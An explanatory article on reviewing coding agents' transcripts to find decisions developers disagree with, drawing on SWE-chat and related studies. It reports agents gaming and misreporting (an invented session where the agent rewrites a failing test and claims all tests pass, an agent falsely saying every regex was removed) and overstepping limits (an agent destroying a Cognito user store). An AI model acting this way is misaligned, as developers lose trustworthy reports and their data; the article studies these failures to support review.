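# Reviewing coding agents' transcripts to find decisions developers disagree with

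## What a coding agent's transcript contains

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by itself. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and stops when it has a result to report. Developers use coding agents through programs like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A request may be a single sentence, which leaves the agent to decide details such as which file to change or whether an old test still applies. The program records the agent's work, in order, in a transcript. Transcript review means reading that record to find choices the developer would have made differently, and deciding what to correct.

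Coding agents make many choices that developers didn't ask for. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. The sessions contain about 229,000 developer prompts and 2 million tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. That is nearly nine actions per prompt. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote practically all of the code committed to the project. Most turns are short, but about one in a thousand lasts close to an hour or more, and few people watch the terminal for that long.

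### The loop that produces the record

The model only produces text. A program called the harness gives the model its tools, instructions and permissions, and carries out the actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code is one such harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one cycle in detail. The harness first assembles a prompt that contains a description of the folders the agent may write to, rules on when to ask for permission, any instructions the developer keeps on file, the current directory, and then the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as printing README.md. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt under a shared identifier, and sends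 the whole prompt back. A single turn can include hundreds of these cycles.

Codex resends the history with every request because OpenAI designed each request to stand alone. The agent needs the list of earlier steps to take the next one, so the transcript is almost a by-product of running the agent.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write the record of one request as

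$$\tau = \langle u_0,\; (m_1, c_1, o_1),\; (m_2, c_2, o_2),\; \dots,\; (m_k, c_k, o_k),\; m_{\mathrm{final}} \rangle.$$

Here $\tau$ is the transcript, which the paper calls a trajectory, and $u_0$ is the developer's request. Each bracket holds one round of the loop, and there are $k$ rounds. In each round, $m_i$ is the message the agent writes, $c_i$ is the tool call with its arguments, such as the exact command, and $o_i$ is the observation, or what the call returned. The closing message, $m_{\text{final}}$, is the agent's report of what it did. The order matters because a failed test followed by an edit and a pass looks like a repair, whereas an edit made after the last test run is untested.

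The formula covers one request, but a developer usually makes several, so a real session is several such sequences end to end. The developer can also send a correction in the middle of a sequence, which Claude Code passes to the model once the current tool calls finish. $u_0$ doesn't contain everything the model was told, because Claude Code adds reminders of its own and the standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which it loads at the start of every session. Anthropic suggests checking these additions if the agent follows a rule that the developer never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to commits.

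### A short invented session

The following session is invented. The project is a small shop's order system, and the developer has asked for a bug fix.

| Entry | Message | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Developer's request: the order export crashes when a customer has no email address; fix it and keep the file format unchanged | | |
| 1 | Plan to find the export code | Search the repository for `export_orders` | Matches in `exporter.py` and `legacy/nightly.py` |
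| 2 | Customers without an address are probably test accounts, so the export can leave them out | Edit `exporter.py` to skip them | Edit succeeds |
| 3 | Plan to run the exporter's tests | Run `tests/test_exporter.py` | 14 pass, 1 fails: expected 3 rows, found 2 |
| 4 | None | Edit the failing test to expect 2 rows | Edit succeeds |
| 5 | None | Run `tests/test_exporter.py` again | 15 pass |
| $m_{\text{final}}$ | Report that the export no longer crashes and that all tests pass | | |

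A reviewer starts from the request, because it sets the expected behaviour. This request rules out a crash and a changed format, but leaves open how to handle a customer with no address. An empty cell and a missing row would both stop the crash, and a shop owner would probably care a good deal which one they got.

Reviewers can find an agent's plans and assumptions in its messages. In round 2, the agent assumes that the customers are test accounts, although the developer had not said so and the agent never looked at the customer data. A message can also give an incomplete or untrue account of why the agent acted. Some rounds have no message, and Crosley (2026) observes in *Agent Sessions Are the Real Commit Messages We Discard* that most agents do not explain their reasons unless someone makes them.

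The tool calls show the scope of the work. The agent found a second file that uses the export but never opened it, ran only one test file though the project may have more, and changed a test. It mentioned none of this. The results of the calls are the evidence, and the important one here is the failure in round 3, because the expected three rows suggested that the missing customer belonged in the file.

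Much of a transcript's value comes from comparing the agent's messages with the results, which Luo and colleagues recommend for finding untested assumptions and claims that go beyond what was checked. In its closing message, the agent claims that all tests pass, but the transcript shows only that the fifteen tests in one file pass, one of them because the agent changed that test's expected result.

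Luo and colleagues describe a real case from a task on cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. Developers can register a hook, a function that cattrs should call when it builds a certain type. The task was to add a mode that keeps the valid fields when others fail to convert. At step 8, the agent wrote that it would build a separate code path for this mode and that the path would still use the registered hooks. A second agent, reviewing the change with access to the transcript, tested this. It registered a hook that always returns an object containing 999, ran the new path, and got an object containing 1, because the new code had bypassed the hook. The reviewer got the idea for the test from the agent's message, but had to run it to find out that there was a defect.

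### Where transcripts are kept

Claude Code and Codex both save transcripts on the developer's own machine as JSONL, a text format with one structured record per line. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code stores one file per session in a folder for each project under `~/.claude/projects/`. Each line holds a message, a tool use or its result, a record of a request to the model, or metadata. The layout changes between versions, so a script that parses the files can break with any update, and Anthropic directs users to an export command that produces readable text. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so a team that wants to review a full quarter has to lengthen that period or archive the files as sessions end.

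Codex keeps its files under `~/.codex/sessions/`, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. It sorts them by date instead of by project, according to *paths.rs* in toolpath_codex, a library for reading them. GitHub's Copilot CLI has a similar folder, which GitHub describes as holding a complete record of each session. There can be too many files for anyone to read in full. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of a monitoring tool, reports about 3,000 files on one development machine, with 365,825 records and more than a gigabyte of data.

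A local file also doesn't show a reviewer which conversation led to a line of code. A second kind of tool records that link. Entire, an open-source logger, distinguishes the session, the whole conversation, from the checkpoint, the part of the record it saves when the developer commits (saves a change into the project's history). Entire's *Capture Checkpoints* explains that hooks in the agent, small scripts that run at set moments, collect the prompts, the transcript and the list of changed files. Hooks in Git, the version-control program, then write an identifier into the commit message. The record is stored in a separate part of the repository, outside the working history. A long session with four commits yields four checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. Scarlett (2026) points out that when a developer pushes checkpoints to a shared server, colleagues can also inspect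 how a change came about.

Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from more than 54,000 Entire checkpoints in over 700 public repositories. Tying checkpoints to commits skews the sample, because Entire creates no checkpoint when the agent changed no files or when no commit followed, unless the developer attaches the session later. The sample can therefore miss runs that developers gave up on in annoyance, which are likely to contain decisions they disagreed with.

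Memento, an extension to Git, takes a simpler approach and attaches the transcript to the commit as a note, leaving the commit itself unchanged. Crosley argues for doing this routinely because a message such as "refactor auth module" discards nearly all the reasoning behind 90 minutes of agent work. He also reports other developers' objections that a transcript runs to thousands of lines, most of them irrelevant to the final change, and may contain passwords, internal addresses or code from other files. He estimates that a 90-minute session produces 500 kilobytes to 2 megabytes of raw text. Some of those developers would store a summary instead. A summary is shorter, but it could easily omit an unannounced step like round 4 of the invented session, which is the step a reviewer would most want to see.

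### Subagents and compaction

Two features of current harnesses make a transcript more complicated than one request and one list of rounds. Both exist because of the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts for a side task, such as searching a large codebase. It works in its own context window. Anthropic specifies that the subagent's calls and results stay in that window and that only its final message returns to the agent that started it. In the notation above, the call $c_i$ hands over a task, and the observation $o_i$ is the final message of another complete transcript. A reader who opens only the main file sees the conclusion without the work behind it. Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a separate file, but by default subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers deep. In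 SWE-chat, the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. According to OpenAI, as of June 2026 Codex started subagents only when the developer explicitly asked for them.

Delegation also changes what information an agent has. A subagent starts without the earlier conversation and works from a task description that the main agent writes, unless it is a fork, Anthropic's term for a copy of the main conversation. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, for exploring and for planning, also skip the CLAUDE.md file, so Anthropic advises developers to restate any rule these subagents must follow, such as ignoring a certain folder. If a subagent breaks a rule, the task description it received is the first thing to read.

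Compaction is the replacement of older conversation by a summary when the context window fills up. Suppose the harness compacts everything up to round $j$ into a summary $s$. From then on the model no longer works from $u_0$ and all the rounds so far, but from

$$\langle s, (m_{j+1}, c_{j+1}, o_{j+1}), \ldots \rangle$$

together with the instructions that the harness supplies. In Claude Code the summary keeps the developer's requests and key pieces of code, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Even when a developer resumes the session later, Claude Code does not reload the messages that it summarised.

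This can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the developer had told the agent at nine in the morning to keep the file format unchanged, and the agent changed it at four in the afternoon. A reviewer who saw the morning's exchange would conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, when it may no longer have had it in context. If the instruction was lost, repeating it more firmly would not help for long, but moving it into CLAUDE.md would. With Claude Code, the reviewer can at least check the summary. Bolin says Codex's newer method returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which preserves the model's understanding but can't be read by reviewers.

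### Reviewing the process and reviewing the output

Developers had ways of checking code long before there were transcripts, and each way answers a different question.

A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes. A reviewer who reads it asks what changed and whether the new code is acceptable. Codex's own review command starts a separate reviewer on a diff that the developer selects. In the invented session, the diff would show the line that skips customers and a number in a test that changed from 3 to 2. An attentive reader might well question the changed number. But the diff would not show that the test had failed before the agent changed it, or that the agent assumed the missing customers were test accounts.

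Running the tests answers whether the code behaves as the tests require. Here it does, all fifteen times, because the agent altered the requirement.

A reviewer reads the transcript to learn how the agent arrived at the result: what it chose where the request left a choice, what it assumed, and what it checked. An agent can follow a sound process and still produce broken code, so transcript review does not replace the other two, but it can help with them. Luo and colleagues found that giving reviewing agents the full transcript raised the average share of known problems they caught, though not in every set-up tested.

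A benchmark score measures how often a given model and harness solve a fixed set of tasks, not what happened in one run on one repository. Most benchmarks also supply complete instructions at the start. But Baumann and colleagues found that in real sessions, the most common type of user keeps a steady goal and corrects the agent's output in detail along the way. Those corrections depend on what a particular developer wants, which a score computed from fixed tests does not measure.

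## What counts as a decision, and what it means to disagree with one

A decision is a point where the request left at least two reasonable ways to continue and the agent took one of them. Anything else the agent does is a step. Most entries in a transcript are steps, such as opening a file the agent is about to edit, which no developer would object to. A reviewer therefore has to find the decisions before comparing them with what the developer wanted. In the invented order-export session, searching the repository for `export_orders` was a step, but skipping the customers who had no email address was a decision, because leaving the cell empty would also have stopped the crash.

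### Decisions and their alternatives

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) formalizes this idea for choices that end up in the code. It defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but give meaningfully different code. Two versions of the code differ meaningfully if they behave differently on at least one input that the prompt doesn't exclude.

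One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered it in seven lines. Its function returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, and returns an empty list if there is no pair. A developer whose other code expects an error when there is no pair will get an empty list instead. Wu also counts the use of a hash map, which is faster than comparing every pair but takes more memory. Both methods can return the same pair for every input, so this choice fits the definition only if "behave differently" includes speed and memory. In a real repository, it should probably also include how easy the code is to change. In a benchmark of 180 generated programs, Wu counted an average of 3.8 assumptions per program, with at least two in each.

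Some of an agent's decisions never reach the code, like leaving the second file closed in the export session. To include such choices, take the notation of Luo and colleagues and write the agent's position just before round $i$ as

$$h_i = \langle u_0,\; (m_1, c_1, o_1),\; \dots,\; (m_{i-1}, c_{i-1}, o_{i-1}) \rangle.$$

Let $A(h_i)$ be the set of moves that a competent developer would call reasonable, given the request and everything else in $h_i$. The agent faces a decision if $A(h_i)$ contains at least two moves that differ in a way the developer using the agent could care about. That developer disagrees with the agent's move if, knowing the alternatives, they would have made a different one, even if the agent's code is sound.

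The word "reasonable" is the weak point in this definition, because nobody can list every member of $A(h_i)$ and two reviewers may disagree about what belongs in it. Language models also struggle to identify decisions. Wu asked models to name the design decisions in a piece of code and compared their answers with a reference list. The best open-source set-up had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 means that a model found every decision on the list and added no false ones.

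Decisions also don't correspond one-to-one with rounds. Another of Wu's examples is a login system of fewer than a dozen lines that contains five assumptions, including that MD5, a weak method, is good enough for storing passwords. An agent could write all of that in a single edit. Leaving a file unopened, however, involves no tool call, and a reviewer will only notice it by comparing what a search returned with what the agent then opened.

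The alternatives are the part of a decision most likely to be missing from any record. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, uses the term "decision shadow" for the options a developer or agent considered and the reasons for rejecting them, which a commit loses. Researchers in a tradition called design rationale argue for recording such reasons in a structured form. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) applies this idea to agents, with an assistant that asks the programmer about design choices and keeps the answers in an editable record linked to the code. Without such a tool, the reviewer can see what the agent did but must work out the alternatives.

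### Silent decisions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents and vague queries, sorts agents' responses to a gap in a request into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. A decision is silent if the agent did not tell the developer about it. This happens whenever the agent misses the gap, and also when it notices the gap but doesn't mention its decision.

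Some decisions fall in between. In the export session, the agent mentioned its guess about test accounts in round 2 but not in its closing message. A developer watching the terminal could have objected, but one who came back an hour later and read only the closing message would never have learned of the guess. So for long runs, it makes sense to call such a decision silent too.

Even when an agent announces a choice, the developer may not read the announcement. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers reviewed the diff after 67% of the agent responses that changed code, but reviewed the explanation after only 31%. They had followed the agent's work live for 95% of those responses, which is hardly possible during an overnight run.

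Before building Atlas, a workspace for reviewing long agent runs, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers for 40 to 70 minutes each. The participants worked in fields such as machine learning, economics and neuroscience, and used coding agents daily or almost daily. Their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why.

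Some of their complaints were about direction, meaning which question to pursue or which approach to take. One participant watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Another described choices the agent made without telling him as "forks in the road" where it could have gone five different ways. He said the agent had picked one as a matter of taste, and that it should have told him because it has no taste.

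Other complaints were about implementation, meaning how the agent carried out the work once the direction was set. One participant discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. An incorrect if-statement ruined another participant's entire experiment, and they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

A written plan doesn't protect against this. One research engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan, but later found an implementation error that had affected the result. Participants said that their plans fixed the overall task but left open which hypotheses came first and how to resolve ambiguities. Checking a run against its plan therefore mostly checks its direction. Implementation choices matter too, and Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence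 for Software Quality Assurance* that a local choice can have consequences across a whole system.

Every participant delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant, and less when they couldn't. One participant, whose agent sometimes laid out its options with reasons, reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. If the agent had followed its top recommendation without asking, about one in five of those choices would have gone against the participant's wishes. The 80% figure is one person's recollection. The interviews show that experienced users miss consequential choices and that some find out by luck, but 12 interviews about research work can't show how common these problems are in ordinary development.

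### Errors, violations, misreadings and rejected choices

When a reviewer dislikes something in a transcript, it may be any of four things. The examples below are variations on the order export, where the developer asked the agent to fix the crash without changing the file format.

| Finding | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The fix also drops customers who do have an address | Any competent developer would call it wrong |
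| Violation | The agent adds a column to the file | The text of the instruction |
| Misreading | The agent leaves customers out, but the developer meant every order to appear | What the developer meant when asking |
| Rejected choice | The agent writes an empty cell, but the developer would have written "none" | This developer's preference |

Errors and violations both lie outside $A(h_i)$, errors because no competent developer would accept them and violations because the developer has ruled them out. Misreadings and rejected choices lie inside it, which makes them harder to recognise. By this definition the incorrect if-statement was a mistake, since the agent had no second reasonable option to weigh, but reviewers will still want to find it.

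*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts developers' objections in 20,574 recorded sessions into categories, several of which match the table. In one violation, a developer asked for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In a forgivable misreading, another developer who wanted separate pages to click through asked for pagination and got infinite scroll, a list that grows as the user moves down the page. Violations can be hard to spot when the agent reports that it complied. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer describes telling an agent to remove every regex (a text-matching pattern). The agent left some in place but reported that they were all gone.

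The same fact can belong in different rows depending on the request. The limit of 20 samples was a violation if the researcher's instructions called for 2,000, but a silent decision, and a sensible one for a quick trial, if nobody had set a number. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a borderline case between error and underspecification. An agent moving an old system to new code carried over the rules that the old code stated as explicit validations, but missed rules in optional parameters and configuration values, including one that stopped users from deleting certain codes. Leaving that rule out is an error if the task is to reproduce the old system. But old systems also contain filters that nobody would mind losing, and only the owner can identify them.

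Misreadings and rejected choices are the easiest to confuse. In a misreading, the developer already had something in mind when they made the request, and the agent might have found evidence of it, such as the failing test in the export session. If the developer never thought about missing addresses until they opened the finished file, the agent couldn't have misread their intent, so the disagreement is a rejected choice.

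No test catches a rejected choice when the agent makes it, because a test compares what the code does with an expected result that somebody has to supply. If moves $a$ and $b$ both belong to $A(h_i)$, every test that follows from the request alone passes on both, since a test that failed on $b$ would mean that the request had excluded $b$. Once the developer has said that they want "none", it takes a minute to write a test that accepts "none" and fails on an empty cell. Tests that the agent writes don't help, because tests from the same workflow may repeat the assumptions in the code, as Ullrich and colleagues note. In the export session, the agent rewrote the test to match its own choice.

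Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, encountered this difference when they built a benchmark for models that monitor coding agents. For one part, they took programs with detailed documents and changed five documented behaviours in each, such as replacing exact matching with approximate matching in a score. The existing tests still passed, but the researchers could write a new test for every change because the document stated the correct behaviour. For another part, they used real SWE-chat sessions in which a developer had pushed back on a consequential decision. They took the answer from the developer's later message, which they hid from the monitors. They observe that a choice may be reasonable and still need the user's judgement.

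A model judge, a language model that grades transcripts by written criteria, can't supply the missing preference. When Tang and colleagues used a model to extract developers' objections from sessions, it also flagged agent behaviour that fell short of the model's standards for good conduct but that the developer hadn't complained about, so they had to add a second pass to remove those findings. They also left preferences out of their study because chat logs don't show them reliably. A preference enters their data only if the developer stated it, and the agent's departure from it then counts as a violation. For example, one developer asked for a minimal script, and the agent added checks for data that was already clean. The largest collection of developer complaints so far must therefore be missing many choices that developers rejected.

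### Hard cases

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes a habit that most users of coding agents will recognise. The programmer mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. When pushed to look for the root cause of a bug, the agent often found it, wrote that fixing it would be a lot of work, and patched the symptom further down. This counts as a decision because the agent named both alternatives itself. It also announced its choice, but it went straight on, which gave the developer little chance to object. The patch is a violation if the request was to fix the root cause. If the request was only to find it, the patch is a defensible choice, and a team with a release that evening might prefer it. This programmer was also short of time, but rejected the patches because they fitted only the cases at hand. The reviewer can also check whether the proper fix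 really was a lot of work.

Sometimes a choice looks odd only because the reviewer hasn't read what led to it. *Why I've started channeling agent defaults instead of fighting them*, a post from the testing-software company mabl, describes a colleague asking why an agent had used a custom XPath selector (a hand-written address for an element on a web page) when nobody had told it to. The agent's reasoning trace showed that it was reacting to a failure earlier in the session. The colleague had judged the choice against the options that looked reasonable from outside, in effect $A(u_0)$, but the failure had already changed the options. The post adds that a decision can have an internal logic and still be wrong, so the reviewer may disagree even after reading the trace, but with a better idea of what to change.

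Developers also change their minds when they see the result. Someone asks for a summary of sales, gets a chart, and realises that they need a table. If the agent had asked beforehand, they would have said they wanted a chart. This seems more like a new request than a disagreement with the agent's decision. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) allows for such changes in the simulated developers it uses to replay recorded sessions with new agents. Each thing a simulated developer wants comes with conditions for raising or dropping it, and these can include learning a new fact. Counts of pushback are less precise. SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) counts it as a correction when a user supplies missing information, so some corrections involve no disagreement.

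The practical test for disagreement is to show the developer the situation the agent faced and the options it had, without the result, and ask which option they would have picked. Showing the options matters because people's preferences can change when they see alternatives. When Kim and colleagues had 16 users read replays of their own sessions with three different agents, 14 changed how they ranked the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. These rankings were of whole agents, so they are only weak evidence about single decisions, but they are still a reason to distrust an objection from someone who has seen only one way of doing the job.

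Two developers can disagree about the same decision without either being mistaken, as when one wants "none" in the cell and the other wants it empty. A disagreement always belongs to a particular person, so reporting that the agent chose badly is incomplete without identifying who disagrees. Differences between users are large enough to affect which agent suits them. When Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 recorded tasks, the best model depended on how the users steered, for example whether they gave details at the start or raised requests as situations came up.

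Reviewers can often agree that a choice needed someone's approval without agreeing on what the choice should have been. Human reviewers for Sun and colleagues judged whether each of 100 real sessions contained a consequential decision, what evidence supported it and how critical it was. They reached final agreement on 93 sessions, but they did not have to say what they would have done.

### The hindsight problem

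Developers usually know how a run ended before they read its first decision, and the ending is often why they are reading. But the agent didn't know the ending when it chose, so a fair judgement of the choice can use only $h_i$ and whatever the agent could have looked up at that point.

People tend to judge decisions partly by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how each turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking, or the person who did it, higher when the result was good. The original first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692, found the effect again. A related error is hindsight bias,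 in which people who have learned an outcome overestimate how likely it had been. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) recounts research on this bias going back to Fischhoff in 1975. An incorrect if-statement can look obvious to someone who already knows that it ruined the experiment.

Using a model as the reviewer doesn't remove the bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, set up 256 simulated tasks with two tools each. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, the agent had picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson alongside the full log and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4%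 when they read an irrelevant note instead. Telling the lesson writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome lowered the rate only to 7.5%.

Some of that 11.6% is reasonable. The effect was much larger where the log didn't state that failures were independent, and in those cases a fresh failure could have indicated a real fault. Six of the models accounted for most of the effect, and the tasks were artificial, with no tool running. Still, the situation is close to that of a developer who adds a rule to CLAUDE.md after one bad run.

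A run can also reach a good outcome through a poor process. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Sahoo and colleagues that found a deficient process, such as retrying blindly or skipping verification, in 10.7% of runs that passed their tests. A developer who opens transcripts only after failures will miss these runs.

On the other hand, knowing what happened later can reveal what an action was for. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models score how much each action had helped in text-based household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. Each model scored an action once from the record up to that point and once from the whole record with the outcome label removed. All six gave higher average scores with the whole record. The scored actions all came from successful attempts, so this could be the same bias again. But a further test suggests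 that the models also gained useful information from the later steps. With the whole record, the model studied most closely scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than actions that changed nothing. A judge that simply rewarded success would have scored both alike. When the researchers asked instead whether the task would succeed, the gap shrank to 0.05. Nobody has shown the same for coding runs, but the wording of the question probably matters there too.

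So a reviewer can use the ending to find the decisions that mattered, then set it aside to judge them. This is most reliable when the person judging hasn't seen the ending. Sun and colleagues gave their monitors only the part of each session before the developer's objection, and a team can do the same by asking a colleague to read up to the decision and write down what they would do before reading on. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting training data, similarly hides which of two routes was the agent's default.

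Not knowing a fact doesn't excuse an agent's decision if one quick tool call would have revealed it. In the export session, the agent never looked at the customer data, although one query might have shown whether those customers were test accounts. The transcript can also contain information the agent no longer had when it made a decision. Because of compaction, an instruction given in the morning may have been missing from the model's context by the afternoon.

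A developer can still reverse a choice that the agent made on good grounds. If the accounts department can't read empty cells, the file has to change, even if leaving them empty seemed sensible at the time. Hindsight is harmful when the developer also concludes that the agent decided badly and writes a rule to stop it from deciding that way again.

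## What developers object to in recorded sessions

The easiest disagreements to find in a transcript are the ones the developer typed, such as "undo that" after the agent did something they didn't want. Most of the large-scale evidence about disagreement consists of this kind of visible pushback (corrections, rejections and failure reports). The numbers come mainly from SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, and from a study of developers' objections by Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their 20,574 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were separate.

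### How often developers push back

Baumann and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give each developer prompt one of four labels, based on the conversation up to that prompt. In a correction, the developer supplies missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes direction. In a rejection, the developer refuses or reverts the work without saying what should replace it. In a failure report, the developer says that the result doesn't work. Every other prompt is labeled "no pushback". The researchers separately count interruptions, where the developer stops the agent mid-turn.

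The published rates cover Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the dataset. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%, about half of all turns combined. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in roughly 3% of turns. The pushback rate was similar whether the agent wrote all or none of the committed code, and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

The agent doesn't necessarily get every second turn wrong, because the labelling instructions count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. The labelling model is also instructed to lean towards pushback if it is unsure and the prompt contains words such as "wrong" or "you missed". Another model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so a lot of the pushback is probably ordinary steering in sessions that ended well.

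The labels are also noisy. The 45.7% comes from Qwen3.5-9B, which was tested on 100 prompts and matched the agreed human labels on whether a prompt was pushback for only 79% of them, and on the exact label for 67%. Two people who labelled the same 90 prompts agreed with each other more often, at 94.4% and 88.9%. GPT-5.4 also did better than Qwen3.5-9B, at 83% and 74%, but the researchers chose the smaller model because each label requires reading a long transcript, which makes a large model expensive.

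Developers often seem to interrupt Claude Code when it has just laid out its choices and hasn't yet acted on them. Claude Code can draw up a plan before it edits anything, and the tool call that ends the planning accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to the code by replaying each file edit in order, tagging every line by its origin, and comparing the result with what the developer committed. Of all the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Excluding lines the agents later rewrote themselves, developers kept 65.4%. The biggest loss came from developers deleting 29.8% of agent-written lines. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

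A developer who deletes an agent's code may be objecting to it without saying so, or may just be removing a debugging script that is no longer needed. A line count can't distinguish the two. Developers kept more than average (65.0% of all lines written) in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, which could mean better code or less scrutiny. The figures also come only from the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits.

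The sample consists of 589 developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The mix also changes between releases. The April 2026 release covered 205 repositories, and 44.3% of the agents' code reached a commit, a figure that older papers still quote. By September there were 707 repositories, and the share had risen to 59.4%. Agents may well have improved in those months, but the rise doesn't reliably measure that improvement because so many projects were new to the sample. The dataset also misses abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these made up one session in five and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 58.6.

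### From sessions to episodes

Tang and colleagues wanted to know what the objections were about. They added 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files, and had committed to public repositories. Their unit is the episode, in which the agent departs from what the developer said or meant and the developer then objects in writing. GPT-5.4 did the reading, in four steps:

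1. The researchers turn each session into a sequence of turns. They merge the output of subagents into the main agent's turn and cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. The developer's messages stay whole.
2. The model reads the entire session at once, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction from turn 3. For each episode it writes a description, quotes the turns that support it, and rates its own confidence. The researchers drop the low-confidence records.
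3. In a second pass, the model sees only the description and the quotes, and judges whether the quotes support the claim.
4. For each record that passes, the model labels the symptom (what went wrong), the cause, the damage, and whether and by whom the problem was solved.

The third step removed nearly half of the findings. Of 29,896 records, 16,118 survived, or 53.9%.

In 42.28% of the rejected records, the model had applied its own norms where the developer hadn't complained. In the other 57.72%, it had blamed the agent without enough evidence in the log. Most often, in 35.68% of all rejections, it claimed that the agent had never carried out an announced action, when the exported chat may have left out the tool calls. In another 12.96% of all rejections, the session had ended before the agent could finish.

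The model made these mistakes even though the first prompt already included instructions to provide quotations and prefer a short, well-supported list. These general instructions were evidently not enough, but describing the mistakes in the second prompt helped. When the researchers deleted the definitions of the invalid categories from that prompt, the share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 newly admitted records they checked were false.

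A rejected record doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. The study counts only objections, so it rejects an episode in which an agent added a feature nobody asked for and the developer said nothing. Some of these rejected records could be the interesting ones for a team looking for silent decisions.

Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be real. They also rated the model's coverage of 30 sessions, giving an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. So the list is fairly accurate, and reasonably complete for objections that appear in writing.

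In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues count 0.051 episodes per turn, or about one in twenty turns, whereas Baumann and colleagues find pushback in almost every second turn. More than two thirds of those command-line sessions come from SWE-chat, so the difference in samples explains little of this ninefold gap. The definitions explain more, because three messages about the same bug are three instances of pushback but probably one episode, and a change of mind counts as pushback but not as an episode. Tang and colleagues also told their model to record only what had materially held the developer up.

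### What the objections are about

Tang and colleagues sort the episodes into seven symptoms. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | All sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
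| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Many of the constraint violations concern how the agent works, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to, or marking tasks as done without the approval the developer required. In one of the much worse cases, a developer wanted passwordless login on Cognito, Amazon's service for user accounts. The agent changed the infrastructure files, which recreated the store of users and destroyed the existing data. After the developer sent a furious message, the agent proposed a plan that would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues class this as a violated constraint, although they say the agent should have inferred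 the constraint once the loss was visible. The first deletion looks more like an error that any developer would condemn. The 38.33% therefore seems to include violations of some rules that the developer hadn't stated beforehand.

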